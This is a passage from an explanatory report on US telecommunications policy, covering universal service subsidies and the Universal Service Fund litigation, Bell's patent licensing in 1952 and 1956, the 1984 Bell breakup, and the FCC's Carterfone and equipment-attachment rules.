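About 85 percent of households already had a telephone when the large subsidy arrived, and about 93 percent had one by 1980. Even if the subsidy caused the whole increase, about nine in ten of the homes it helped would have had a telephone anyway, unless higher prices without it had made some families give theirs up.

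The subsidy also depended on monopoly. In the example, a rival long-distance company that did not have to collect the extra 25 cents could undercut AT&T without being any more efficient. Companies such as MCI began to do this in the 1970s, before the 1984 breakup of the Bell system. AT&T defended its monopoly by arguing that competition would endanger universal service. Mueller dates the modern meaning of "universal service" to that campaign.

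### Loans for rural telephones

In 1949 Congress let the REA, which had financed the farm power cooperatives, lend for telephone lines too. It lent to both existing telephone companies and new cooperatives. The share of farms with a telephone rose from 38 percent in 1950 to 65 percent by 1959.

Much of that rise came from the total number of farms falling by almost a third, while the number with telephones grew by only 17 percent, from 2.06 million to 2.41 million. The share of farms with telephones had also risen by 13 percentage points in the 1940s, before the REA could lend for telephones. Most of the growth was in the South, where the number of farms with telephones increased by 74 percent in nine years, while in the North it hardly changed. If the loans made a large difference, it was probably in the South, but the census figures do not show which farms the REA's borrowers connected.

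### The Universal Service Fund

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, better known for making local companies share their networks, replaced the hidden subsidies with an open charge. Companies that carry calls between states must pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into the Universal Service Fund. The Fifth Circuit's *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) describes four programmes that the fund pays for:

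- Lifeline takes $9.25 a month off the telephone bills of most of the low-income customers who use it.
- The High Cost programme pays companies to serve rural and other expensive areas at prices close to those in cities.
- E-Rate gives schools and libraries discounts on communications services, with larger discounts in poor and rural areas.
- The Rural Health programme helps rural hospitals and clinics pay for the connections they need to treat patients at a distance.

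Every quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected interstate and international revenue to get the contribution factor, the percentage of that revenue each company owes. Companies may pass the cost on to their customers, and most do. At a factor of 42 percent, a customer with $10 of interstate charges pays up to $4.20 more.

The percentage rises when revenue falls, even if the fund spends no more. The fund spends about $8 billion a year. If it needs $2 billion in a quarter and the companies earn $5 billion, they pay 40 percent. If their revenue drops to $4 billion, they pay 50 percent. Customers have been moving from telephone calls to internet services, which mostly escape the charge. The percentage was 37.0 in the second quarter of 2026 and 42.0 in the last quarter, according to USAC's *Contribution Factors* (2026). Neenan (2026) reports in *USF Contribution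 Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that it will reach 48.3 percent in January 2027, the third record in a row.

### What E-Rate and Lifeline achieved

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan studied E-Rate in California's public schools in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (2006). The programme cut schools' costs by between 20 and 90 percent, depending on how poor their pupils were and whether the school was rural. By 2000, about two-thirds more classrooms had internet connections than would have had them without the subsidy. Goolsbee and Guryan could not find a clear effect on test scores, but they looked only about two years after the discounts began, which gave teachers little time to change how they taught. The study is therefore much better evidence about access than about the eventual benefit.

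Lifeline's effect on access depends on how many recipients would have had a telephone anyway. The economists Christopher Garbacz and Herbert Thompson compared American states in the 1990s and found that such discounts raised telephone ownership only slightly, which suggests that most recipients would have had one without the discount. This makes each extra connection expensive. A discount of $9.25 a month costs $111 a year. If seven in eight recipients would have had a telephone anyway, the programme spends $888 a year for each household it adds. The other seven households still gain $111 each, which for them works as income support.

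### The fund in court

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its taxing power to the FCC, and that the FCC had handed it on to a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), which the FCC set up in 1997 to run the fund. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge 6–3 on June 27, 2025, in FCC v. Consumers' Research. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Court held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance, and that the FCC made the decisions itself, using USAC only for non-binding advice.

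The group then won on a narrower point. On October 15, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the FCC had created USAC without the specific permission it needed from Congress. The court threw out the 38.1 percent charge for the last quarter of 2025. Lide and Stokes (2026, *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*) note that the same reasoning could apply to later quarters, though companies must keep paying for now. The FCC and others have appealed. Neenan (2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*) reported on December 1 that the ruling was due to take effect the following week, and that the FCC had warned the ruling could disrupt the fund immediately.

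## What happened when Bell opened its patents?

Bell ran most American telephones and owned Bell Laboratories, which invented far more than a telephone business could use. In 1934 federal investigators found that Bell was using only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Outsiders needed a licence to build on these inventions, and Bell preferred to license companies that had useful patents to offer in exchange.

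Bell opened its patents twice in the 1950s, both times under pressure from an antitrust suit the government filed in January 1949. In 1952 it licensed the transistor to any company that paid a standard fee, and it taught the licensees how to make one. In 1956 it settled the suit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. Other companies' inventions based on Bell's work increased both times, but much more after the 1952 licensing than after the 1956 settlement, and hardly at all in telephone equipment.

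### The transistor course

A transistor is a small device that switches or amplifies an electric current. Radios and early computers used vacuum tubes for this, but the tubes were bulky and often burned out. Three Bell physicists built the first working transistor in 1947.

In April 1952 Bell held a nine-day course, the Transistor Technology Symposium, for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies. Its engineers explained how the transistor worked and how to manufacture it, including know-how that no patent described. More than 30 companies then bought licences (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*). Each paid a non-refundable $25,000 advance on royalties, about $245,000 in today's money. The royalty was 5 percent of the transistor's selling price until 1953, when Bell cut it to 2 percent. At the lower rate, the advance covered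 the royalties on the first $1.25 million of sales.

No court ordered any of this. The government was suing to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made Bell's equipment, and AT&T's managers did not want high licence prices to draw attention to their market power. Some Bell engineers also hoped that other companies would make the transistor cheaper and more reliable, which would help Bell too. Bell might have licensed the transistor without the lawsuit, though probably on stiffer terms.

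Several of the early licensees did very well. The electronics company Centralab sent a young engineer, Jack Kilby, to the course, and he later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Masaru Ibuka applied for a licence in 1953 for Sony, then a struggling young company. Sony later sold more than 1.5 million of its pocket transistor radios.

### Follow-on invention after 1952

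The transistor would have attracted inventors whatever Bell did, so these stories do not show how much the licences added. Nagler and colleagues tried to measure this with patent citations. For each patent by the Bell researchers who had developed the transistor, they looked for patents from other companies that came out in the same year, belonged to the same technical class and had the same number of citations before 1952. They found matches for 72 of Bell's patents and compared how citations by other companies changed for the two groups.

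Citations to the two groups of patents had followed similar trends before the course. Nagler and colleagues estimate that after it, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 136 percent relative to the comparison group. Citations from later patents in the same technical field rose by 156 percent, and those from other fields rose by 117 percent. So the licences seem to have helped spread the transistor across the economy, as one would hope with a general-purpose technology.

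None of the comparison patents was much like the transistor. The most cited one covered RCA's television apparatus, which was important but had far fewer uses, so citations to the transistor patents might have risen faster after 1952 even without the new terms. Nagler and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compared different groups of companies citing the same Bell patents. IBM, RCA and General Electric already had agreements to share patents with Bell, so the new terms should have changed little for them. Their citations to the transistor patents rose, but much less than citations from patents outside telecommunications. Measured against these three companies, the increase was between 76 and 96 percent. This is probably the safer estimate, because it removes some of the growth that would have happened anyway.

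Nagler and colleagues write that young and small companies made a disproportionate share of the new inventions. Their figures are less clear, because such companies account for about 30 percent of the increase in citations but made 44 percent of the citations to the comparison patents. The study better supports the claim that the gains went to people with no connection to Bell, since citations from former Bell employees and their co-inventors did not rise.

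### Licences, lessons and royalties

Bell sold licences and gave lessons at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Companies that attended a symposium cited the transistor patents about seven times as often as the comparison group would suggest, and those that did not attend about twice as often. But the companies that attended were presumably the most interested, and Bell chose some of them, so they would probably have invented more even without attending.

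Few companies attended Bell's course, and those that had not attended made two-thirds of the extra citations. Citations more than doubled even among companies that had neither attended nor bought one of the first licences. Some of these companies, like Sony, took licences later. Bell also published the course in two volumes, which engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook", so the lessons probably reached many people who had not attended.

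The price of a licence seems to have mattered less than its availability. Citations did not rise any further when the 1956 settlement cut the transistor royalty to zero. But the royalty had been only 2 percent, or $20,000 on each $1 million of transistors sold, so we can infer little about the effect of a 20 percent royalty. The earlier cut from 5 to 2 percent came only a year after the course, when citations were already rising sharply, so we can't separate its effect from that of the licences.

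### The 1956 decree

The government's suit originally sought much more than patent licences. It aimed to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing companies, and make AT&T buy its equipment through competitive bidding. But the Department of Defense relied on Bell Laboratories for military research and lobbied to keep AT&T whole. The Attorney General asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and in June 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents.

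The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and its later patents at reasonable royalties. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already shared patents with Bell, did not get free licences. Bell also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric and its telephone monopoly.

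Investors don't seem to have minded the settlement. AT&T's shares gained about 11 percent relative to other large companies in early 1954, while the company and the government were negotiating it. A congressional committee that investigated the resulting decree in 1959 called it "devoid of merit".

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect with the same matched-patent method. They used only Bell patents from before the lawsuit, so Bell could not have changed what it patented in response, and matched 4,533 of these to about 70,000 from other companies. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954, separated in 1955, when the outline of a deal was becoming known, and came together again around 1960, when many of the Bell patents expired. In between, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 percent more than they would have otherwise.

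Four companies that already shared patents with Bell, including General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, did not cite Bell's patents more often after Bell opened them. This makes it unlikely that Bell's inventions had simply become more useful around 1955.

After the decree, citations to Bell's patents by young, small inventors and companies rose by 32 percent. Citations by everyone else rose by 6 percent, which could be chance. The young, small inventors and companies made about a third of the citations but about 70 percent of the increase. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent, and less to companies that shared their own patents in return. Start-ups with no patents to trade probably gained the most when Bell had to license to anyone.

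The effect was small in absolute terms, at about 940 extra citations over six years for all 7,820 patents, or one for every eight patents. Watzinger and colleagues value the resulting inventions at up to $5.7 billion in today's money, but this assumes that none of them would have existed without the decree. The estimated percentage increase in citations also depends on the method. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put it at 7 percent.

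Nagler and colleagues compared the decree's effects on Bell's other patents with the effects of the 1952 transistor licences. The table shows how much citations rose relative to matched patents.

| Later patents that cite Bell's | Transistor patents, after 1952 | Other Bell patents, after the decree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 136% | 17% |
| In the same technical field | 156% | 30% |
| In other fields | 117% | 5% (may be zero) |

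They conclude that patents do more harm when they cover a general-purpose technology, because they hold back inventors in so many other fields. That may be right, but the two policies also differed. Bell gave transistor licensees a course, and few outsiders had previously been able to get those licences on standard terms. Most of the other patents were older, and companies could already license them for a few percent of sales, so the decree was a smaller change that made them cheaper and easier to get.

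### Why telephone equipment stayed closed

The government had sued because Bell shut rivals out of the market for telephone equipment, but the decree achieved the least in that market. About 42 percent of the free patents were mainly useful for making telephone equipment, yet almost all the extra citations came from patents unrelated to it, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles.

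Rival manufacturers could now use Bell's patents for free, but they still had hardly anyone to sell to. Bell controlled 85 percent of the country's local telephone facilities, and its local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Even Stanley Barnes, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested in 1954 that licensing alone would be "only good window dressing", because competitors could not catch up with Western Electric.

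It seems unlikely that telephone technology had run out of good ideas by then, because Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell kept filing telephone patents at a healthy rate. The published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), again found a lasting increase in invention only outside telecommunications.

The decree also barred Bell from every business outside telecommunications, which may explain some of the difference between the industries. A small maker of measuring instruments, for example, was assured that Bell would never become its competitor. The free licences and the ban took effect together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Whichever mattered more, an inventor gained little from free patents in a market where the patents' owner also controlled the customers. Bell kept that control until 1984, when another government lawsuit, filed in 1974, led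 to its breakup.

### What citations miss

Patent examiners add some citations, so an inventor may never have read a patent that his or her own patent cites. Citing a patent also doesn't require a licence. These counts would leave out a company that bought a transistor licence and made good transistors without patenting anything, as well as the people who bought its radios.

Citations are therefore decent evidence of which kinds of inventors built on Bell's work, but weak evidence of how many manufacturers or households got to use it. They also don't show whether, without the licences, an invention would never have existed or would only have come later. Nagler and colleagues think someone would eventually have come up with the integrated circuit, but doubt that Kilby would have done so by 1959 without the licences.

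Part of the increase in the 1956 figures could also come from companies starting to cite Bell inventions they were already using. A company that used these inventions without a licence had some reason not to cite them, and that reason disappeared when the licences became free.

Watzinger and colleagues also counted all patents, whether or not they cited Bell, in 6,276 narrow technical categories. Applications from other companies grew about 25 percent more in categories with a free Bell patent than in similar ones without, and the gap kept widening after the patents expired. But the gap began to open in 1953, the year before AT&T offered to license its patents, and the categories where Bell had patents had much more patenting to begin with. Some of this growth was probably already under way, perhaps because of the transistor.

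### German patents without German teachers

The United States had opened patents on a large scale once before. During the First World War it confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from German and other enemy owners. From 1919 to 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms, mostly in the first few years.

American firms were far behind German firms in chemistry. In the decade before 1910, German firms had received 70 percent of the American patents on synthetic organic compounds. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared 336 narrow categories of chemistry in which Americans had licensed at least one enemy patent with about 6,900 in which they had not. After 1919, American inventors patented 20 to 25 percent more in the categories with licences.

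As a check, Moser and Voena looked at French inventors, who could not get the licences, and found no increase in the same categories. American firms chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow. But they seem to have mostly chosen fields in which they were weak, and estimates that allow for this choice are slightly higher.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, while citations to the transistor patents rose almost as soon as the course ended. Moser and Voena suggest that American firms needed the time to learn how to make the chemicals. At a trial in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug by following a confiscated German patent, and failed. The German company BASF had left critical details out of its patent on making ammonia, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

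This is some of the best evidence that Bell's course mattered, although the two cases differ in many other ways. Confiscating a patent doesn't give a government the knowledge that the inventor never wrote down. The chemical company Du Pont gained about four times as much from the licences it held as from those that other firms held, which also suggests that firms learned mainly by making the product.

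### Did the owners stop inventing?

Patents exist to reward invention, so forcing owners to share them could mean fewer inventions later. Drug companies often make this argument. When Brazil licensed Merck's HIV drug efavirenz against the company's wishes in 2007, Merck called the move an expropriation that would hurt patients who need new treatments.

Bell did not cut back its research much. For every ten citations that other companies added to Bell's earlier patents after the decree, Bell's own citations to them fell by only about three. It filed slightly fewer patents than it would have if it had kept pace with other companies in the same fields. Bell Laboratories grew from 6,000 staff in 1950 to 10,000 in 1955 and 15,000 in 1965. Its research moved towards telecommunications, the only business still open to Bell.

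Still, Bell is an easy test of whether a company will keep doing research after opening its patents. Regulators let it charge enough to earn a set return on its investment, so it did not depend on patent royalties. It could also charge reasonable royalties on anything it patented after January 1956, so new research paid almost as well as before.

The German firms that lost their American patents had no such protection. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, by Baten, Bianchi and Moser, examines nearly 80,000 chemical patents that Germany granted between 1900 and 1930. After 1918, German inventors patented 28 percent more in fields where Americans had licensed German-owned patents than in other fields.

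In a summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank, the researchers add that the rise was 17 percent for high-quality patents, so some of the growth came from less valuable ones. The firms whose patents Americans had licensed also patented more than other German firms did. The increase was largest in fields that had seen little competition before, and more inventors entered the affected fields. Baten and colleagues think the threat of competition pushed established firms to invent. The size of the increase is not settled, since Smith School of Business' *When Breaking Patent Rights Is Good for Innovation* reports increases of 38 and 25 percent for the same research, presumably from another version.

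These were one-off events that applied to existing inventions. A firm deciding whether to fund research cares about what will happen to its next patent. Germans had reason to see the confiscation as punishment for the war, and under the decree Bell could still earn money from its future patents. If a government routinely opened every important patent, firms might well do less research or keep more of it secret, but none of these studies tests that.

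Bell reacted to the prospect of losing royalties. The decree made its patents free to license if they were granted before it took effect, and available at a reasonable price if they were granted later. In the first half of 1955, when the terms of the deal were becoming clear, Bell's applications from 1953 began to take noticeably longer than other companies' to get through the patent office. Its applications from 1949 had shown no such delay. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell was trying to delay its newest patents until after the decree took effect.

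## Did breaking up the telephone monopoly widen access?

Breaking up Bell let many more companies sell telephone equipment and long-distance calls, but it hardly changed how many homes had a telephone. About 92 percent of American households had one when the breakup took effect in 1984, and about 93 percent did six years later.

### How Bell kept rivals out

In the 1970s AT&T owned the Bell System, including most of the country's local telephone lines. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022), the main study of how the breakup affected invention, reports that AT&T also had about 85 percent of the long-distance market, through its Long Lines division, and 82 percent of the equipment market, through Western Electric. Bell employed about a million people, and its revenue was 1.7 percent of national output, compared with 1.3 percent for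 Apple in 2020.

The local lines were the bottleneck for both rival long-distance carriers and equipment makers. An equipment maker needed the local companies to buy its products or at least let customers plug them in. Bell had a motive to refuse because state regulators held down local charges, which left long distance and equipment more profitable than local service. Economists disagree about how strong that motive was, and federal regulators were supposed to prevent this kind of exclusion.

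Long-distance competition was largely unplanned. Around 1970 the FCC let new companies sell private lines, which are dedicated connections for businesses. In 1974 one of them, MCI, started using its lines to sell ordinary long-distance calls without permission. The FCC tried to stop it, but the federal courts overruled the FCC. Bell had not designed its switches to serve a rival carrier, so MCI customers had to dial a local number and a long code before the number they were calling, while Bell customers dialled only the number.

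### The suit and the settlement

The Justice Department sued in November 1974. It accused Bell of refusing to connect rival carriers and rival equipment, and of steering its own purchases to Western Electric. The trial did not begin until 1981. The Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration wanted a settlement, but William Baxter, who ran the government's case, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T settled in January 1982, on these terms:

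- AT&T gave up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies, often called the Baby Bells. It kept long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories.
- The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on the same terms, a requirement known as equal access.
- The regional companies could not make telephone equipment or carry calls beyond set zones. Some zones covered one city, and one covered all of South Dakota. They also needed the court's approval to sell information services.

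AT&T also escaped the 1956 decree, which had kept it out of the computer business, and this may be one reason it agreed.

The government reasoned that a local telephone company that didn't sell long-distance service or equipment would have no reason to shut out companies that did, so a breakup should need less policing than a rule against discrimination. But the trial judge, Harold Greene, supervised the settlement for twelve years. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, reports that the court received 35 to 40 requests for exemptions a year at first, and that by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. The internet made the job harder, because it was unclear whether a connection to a server in another state counted as a long-distance call. Congress replaced the settlement with new rules in 1996.

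### Who invented more

Watzinger and Schnitzer counted patents by American inventors from 1970 to 1990. They treated one of the patent office's narrow technical groups as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared these 232 groups with 6,144 others in the same broader fields.

Patenting in the two sets of groups moved together until 1982 and then diverged. Over the next eight years, inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in the telecommunications groups than expected from the comparison groups (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent). That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents by American inventors. The inventions were also more varied, with new patents in about 7 percent more technical niches.

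Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell's successors with a stand-in for an unbroken Bell, a weighted combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that matched Bell's patenting before 1982. The successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the stand-in, a drop of 24 percent. But they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations, compared with a similar stand-in.

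IBM made up half of the first stand-in for Bell, but it is an awkward comparison because the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day AT&T settled. If IBM then patented more freely, Bell's decline looks larger than it was. The data also stop in 1990, before AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Laboratories as Lucent.

Other changes in the early 1980s could also have raised patenting. Software became easier to patent, and a new federal appeals court for patent cases may have encouraged companies to file more. But leaving out software and data patents lowers the estimate only to 16 percent. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4 to about 6 percent of sales, so they were probably doing more research as well as filing more patents. Engineers may also have moved into telecommunications from neighbouring fields, and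 this is harder to rule out. Because those fields are the comparison group, the estimate would then include some inventions that would otherwise have been made there.

Firms that already had patents accounted for 63 percent of the increase, and firms already active in the same field for about half. They seem to have been waiting for customers. Western Electric's share of the equipment that Bell's local companies bought fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Free patents had failed to open this market in 1956. Foreign manufacturers gained too, and the United States went from a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988.

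Bell had also held back some of its own ideas. One of its engineers developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they thought people would make fewer calls if a machine might record them. Schnitzer and Watzinger add, in a shorter article on the breakup, that AT&T sold only black telephones for about seventy years.

### The Standard Oil comparison

Watzinger and Schnitzer looked for the same pattern in the breakup of Standard Oil, which had used its control of pipelines and its deals with railways to keep rival refiners out. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting it into 34 companies. Patents in oil-related fields then rose by 14.9 percent relative to similar fields, with an interval of 5 to 25 percent.

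This evidence is weaker. Patent records from before 1910 rarely name the company, so Watzinger and Schnitzer identified oil-related fields by searching for the word "oil" in patents from 1931 to 1940. A field with many oil patents twenty years later probably grew, whatever the cause. Car ownership was also growing very quickly, and the price of gasoline nearly doubled between 1909 and 1917, which gave everyone a reason to invent better refining methods.

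Crandall doubts that the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil did much. Standard's rivals had about 15 percent of the domestic market for refined oil products in 1899. By 1911 they supplied nearly 70 percent of the fuel oil and 34 percent of the gasoline, mainly because new oilfields in Texas, Oklahoma and California were too big for Standard to control. He finds that the breakup had no visible effect on prices or output. The two findings are compatible, since invention can increase while prices stay the same, but together they are weak evidence that the breakup helped the people who bought the oil.

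### What callers paid

Long-distance prices fell after 1984, and there are at least three explanations.

The simplest explanation for lower prices is competition. AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90 percent in 1984 to 65 percent in 1990 and 44.5 percent in 1997, and a company losing market share that fast has a reason to cut prices.

New technology is another possible explanation for the fall in long-distance prices. Noll (1997), in *A Study of Long-distance Rates*, plotted AT&T's price for a three-minute call between New York and Los Angeles from 1915 to 1993. It fell at a fairly steady percentage rate for nearly 80 years. It rose in the early 1980s, dropped sharply after the breakup, and was back on the old trend by 1990. The cost of carrying a call also fell sharply over the decades. The first coaxial cable system carried 1,800 conversations at once in 1946, and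 the one AT&T installed in 1978 carried 132,000. Noll concludes that neither competition nor the breakup had any real effect on prices. But the price did not fall at all between 1945 and 1959, so the trend was not automatic, and we cannot infer from it what AT&T would have charged in 1990 without the breakup.

The third explanation is that regulators moved costs from one bill to another. For decades they had charged much of the cost of local lines to long-distance callers. After the breakup, long-distance companies paid this money to local companies as access charges, which took 57 percent of AT&T's revenue in 1984 and 46 percent in 1992. Suppose a caller pays 40 cents a minute, of which 22 cents goes to the local company. If the access charge falls by 10 cents and the price by 9, the carrier has passed on most of its saving, but competition has not reduced the carrier's own share of the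 price. Noll cites a 1993 article in which William Taylor and Lester Taylor found that cuts in access charges more than explain the fall in interstate prices. The economist Robert Hall found instead that competition drove prices down rapidly.

The breakup probably deserves some credit for the access-charge reform. While one company owned both the local and long-distance networks, regulators could shift money between them out of public view. Once the two were separate businesses, the subsidy became a visible charge that was hard to defend, and the FCC began to shrink it.

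Not all callers gained equally. Hausman and Sidak, in *Why Do the Poor and the Less-Educated Pay More for Long-Distance Calls?*, found that the basic rate, which customers without a discount plan paid, had been rising for several years. Poorer and less educated customers paid more, probably because they were less likely to have a discount plan.

### Who had a telephone

The reform also added a fixed monthly charge to every home line, which started at $1 in June 1985 and reached $2.60 in July 1987. Basic local service cost about $13 a month at the time. Some observers expected local charges to rise by 50 to 100 percent and many poor families to give up their telephones.

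In a collection of papers on the aftermath of the breakup, Perl, Taylor and colleagues report that local charges rose by less than 30 percent and that the increase had started before 1984. The share of households with a telephone rose from 91.8 percent in March 1984 to 92.5 percent in 1987 and 93.3 percent in 1990. Between 1984 and 1987, the share rose by 2.1 percentage points among Black households and 3.4 points among Hispanic households, compared with 0.7 points overall.

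Incomes were also rising, so isolating the effect of the new charges requires estimating what ownership would have been without them. Lewis Perl and William Taylor estimate that it would have been about 0.6 percentage points higher in 1987, or more than half a million homes, after allowing for cheaper long-distance calls. Their estimate depends heavily on an assumption. The model attributes most of the actual rise in ownership to a growing "taste" for telephones, which they did not measure but carried forward from the 1970s.

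Alexander Belinfante, who was responsible for releasing the ownership figures, disagreed in the same volume. Studies by the local companies found that almost nobody disconnected because of the fixed charge. Most people who lost their service had failed to pay their bills, and most of those had run up large long-distance charges. If so, the reform helped poor families stay connected by making long-distance calls cheaper. Belinfante returned to the question in *The Effects of the Breakup of AT&T on Telephone Penetration* (Hausman, Tardiff and Belinfante, 1993).

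Either way, the effect was small, because nine in ten homes already had a telephone and no policy could have raised that figure by much. The Bell case therefore doesn't show whether a breakup would speed up adoption of a technology that most people still lack.

### Would a rule have been enough?

Crandall accepts that long-distance competition grew quickly after 1984, but he attributes the growth to the equal access rule, which he thinks the FCC could have imposed ten years earlier without a breakup. As evidence, he compares the United States with countries that did not break up their telephone companies.

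| Country | Long distance opened | Local company barred from long distance? | Equal access? | Rivals' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1970s, in effect | Yes, from 1984 | Yes, under the settlement | 35% in 1990, 55% in 1997 |
| Canada | 1992 | No | Yes | 35% in mid-1999 |
| Britain | 1985 | No | No | About 27% in 1998 |

Canada's rivals gained as much ground in seven years as the American ones had in sixteen, counting from MCI's start in 1974. Prices also fell faster in Canada, and by 1998 its carriers earned less per minute than American ones. Crandall suggests that this was because Canada's local companies could compete in long distance while the American ones could not. On this view, the ban on the regional companies did some harm. (Crandall had consulted for Microsoft, which was then fighting a breakup order of its own.)

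The comparison with Canada is not decisive, because a rule that worked there in the 1990s might not have worked against the Bell System in the 1970s. Canada opened its market eight years after the American breakup, and two of its main entrants, AT&T Canada and Sprint Canada, carried the names of large American carriers. By 1984, MCI had been selling long-distance calls in the United States for ten years, with court rulings in its favour, but it had only 4.5 percent of the market. Bell fought or delayed connections throughout. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that the FCC had spent decades trying every milder remedy available to it.

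Equal access also didn't cover equipment. Crandall notes that the market for home telephones was already competitive before 1984, because the FCC had forced Bell to let customers plug in their own. But the local companies still bought nearly all of their equipment from Western Electric, and it is hard to see what would have changed that except separating the buyers from the seller. So a rule might have been enough to open long distance, but opening the equipment market probably required the breakup. The patent study can't test this directly, because every part of the settlement took effect together.

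### The regional companies merge

The seven regional companies soon began to buy one another. SBC, which served Texas and neighbouring states, bought the companies for California and the Midwest in the late 1990s. In 2005 it bought AT&T, its former parent, and took the name. The new AT&T bought the south-eastern company, BellSouth, a year later. The two companies in the north-east merged and became part of Verizon, which bought MCI. Qwest, a newer carrier, bought the last of the seven. By the end of 2006, three companies owned all seven, and the same companies again sold both local and long-distance service.

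The mergers did not restore the old monopoly, because by then most households could get a mobile phone and many could get telephone service from a cable company. The merged companies also did not go back to making their own equipment. AT&T had spun off Lucent, its equipment business, in the 1990s without a court order, because it thought the business would be worth more on its own.

### Why breakups are rare

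Crandall reviewed 423 monopoly cases that the American government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Only 63 ended with a court splitting a company or dissolving an organisation. In 43 of those, the defendants were separate firms that had colluded, often through a trade association, and in 17 the company had grown by mergers. Only three involved a single firm that had done neither. One was AT&T, and the other two were minor cases involving IBM's punch-card business and the *Kansas City Star* newspaper.

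The law explains part of this. A monopoly is legal in the United States if a company got it by being better, so the government must show that the company deliberately shut others out. Courts also worry about damaging a working business. In 1953, a judge refused to split the United Shoe Machinery Corporation partly because it had only one factory. Bell was unusually easy to divide because its local operating companies were already separate units.

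Technology can also change before an antitrust case ends. The government sued IBM in 1969 over its large computers and dropped the case in 1982, by which time IBM no longer sold any of the products it had offered when the case began. More recent attempts to break up technology companies have also failed. An appeals court threw out the order to break up Microsoft in 2001, and in September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

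## Can a regulator make a network owner share with its rivals?

Breakups are rare and slow, so regulators more often keep the owner of a bottleneck intact and order it to deal with its rivals. The FCC has tried this in several ways since the 1960s. Its rules letting outsiders attach equipment and data services to the telephone network worked well, though they took years to take hold. Its attempt to make local telephone companies rent out their networks lasted less than ten years in its full form, and economists still disagree about whether it helped.

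### Plugging in a rival's telephone

In 1959 Thomas Carter of Dallas began selling the Carterfone, which joined a two-way radio system to the telephone network. The operator at the base station put a telephone handset on the device's cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. Carter's company had sold about 3,500 by 1966. AT&T's terms of service banned customers from attaching anything the telephone company had not supplied, and Bell companies told subscribers that the ban covered the Carterfone. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the question of the ban to the FCC.

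AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for its network without controlling everything connected to it, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found that the Carterfone did not harm the network. It struck down AT&T's entire ban on outside devices because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Telephone companies could still keep out harmful equipment and publish technical standards. If they changed the standards to improve the network, manufacturers would have to adapt.

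AT&T's next terms conceded little. Under one condition, which the FCC described in a 1969 order, only the telephone company could supply equipment that dialled, including the ordinary telephone. Customers also had to rent a protective device from the telephone company to connect their own equipment. The states were another obstacle. In early 1974 the FCC declared that they could not override its rulings on customers' equipment, and North Carolina's utility commission immediately appealed, according to the website History of Computer Communications.

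A technical standard finally opened the market. Under registration rules that the FCC adopted in 1975, a manufacturer tested its product against published limits on the electrical signals it could send into the network. Once the manufacturer had registered the product, the telephone company had to let customers connect it through a standard plug. The courts upheld the rules, and by 1978 people could buy a telephone, an answering machine or a modem in a shop and plug it in. Bell still made telephones and had a strong incentive to obstruct other manufacturers, but it only had to provide a working socket for their registered devices to connect.

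### Data services on telephone lines

In the 1960s companies began selling access to distant computers over telephone lines. They depended on the telephone companies for those lines, and the telephone companies wanted to enter the same business. The FCC dealt with the problem in three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries.

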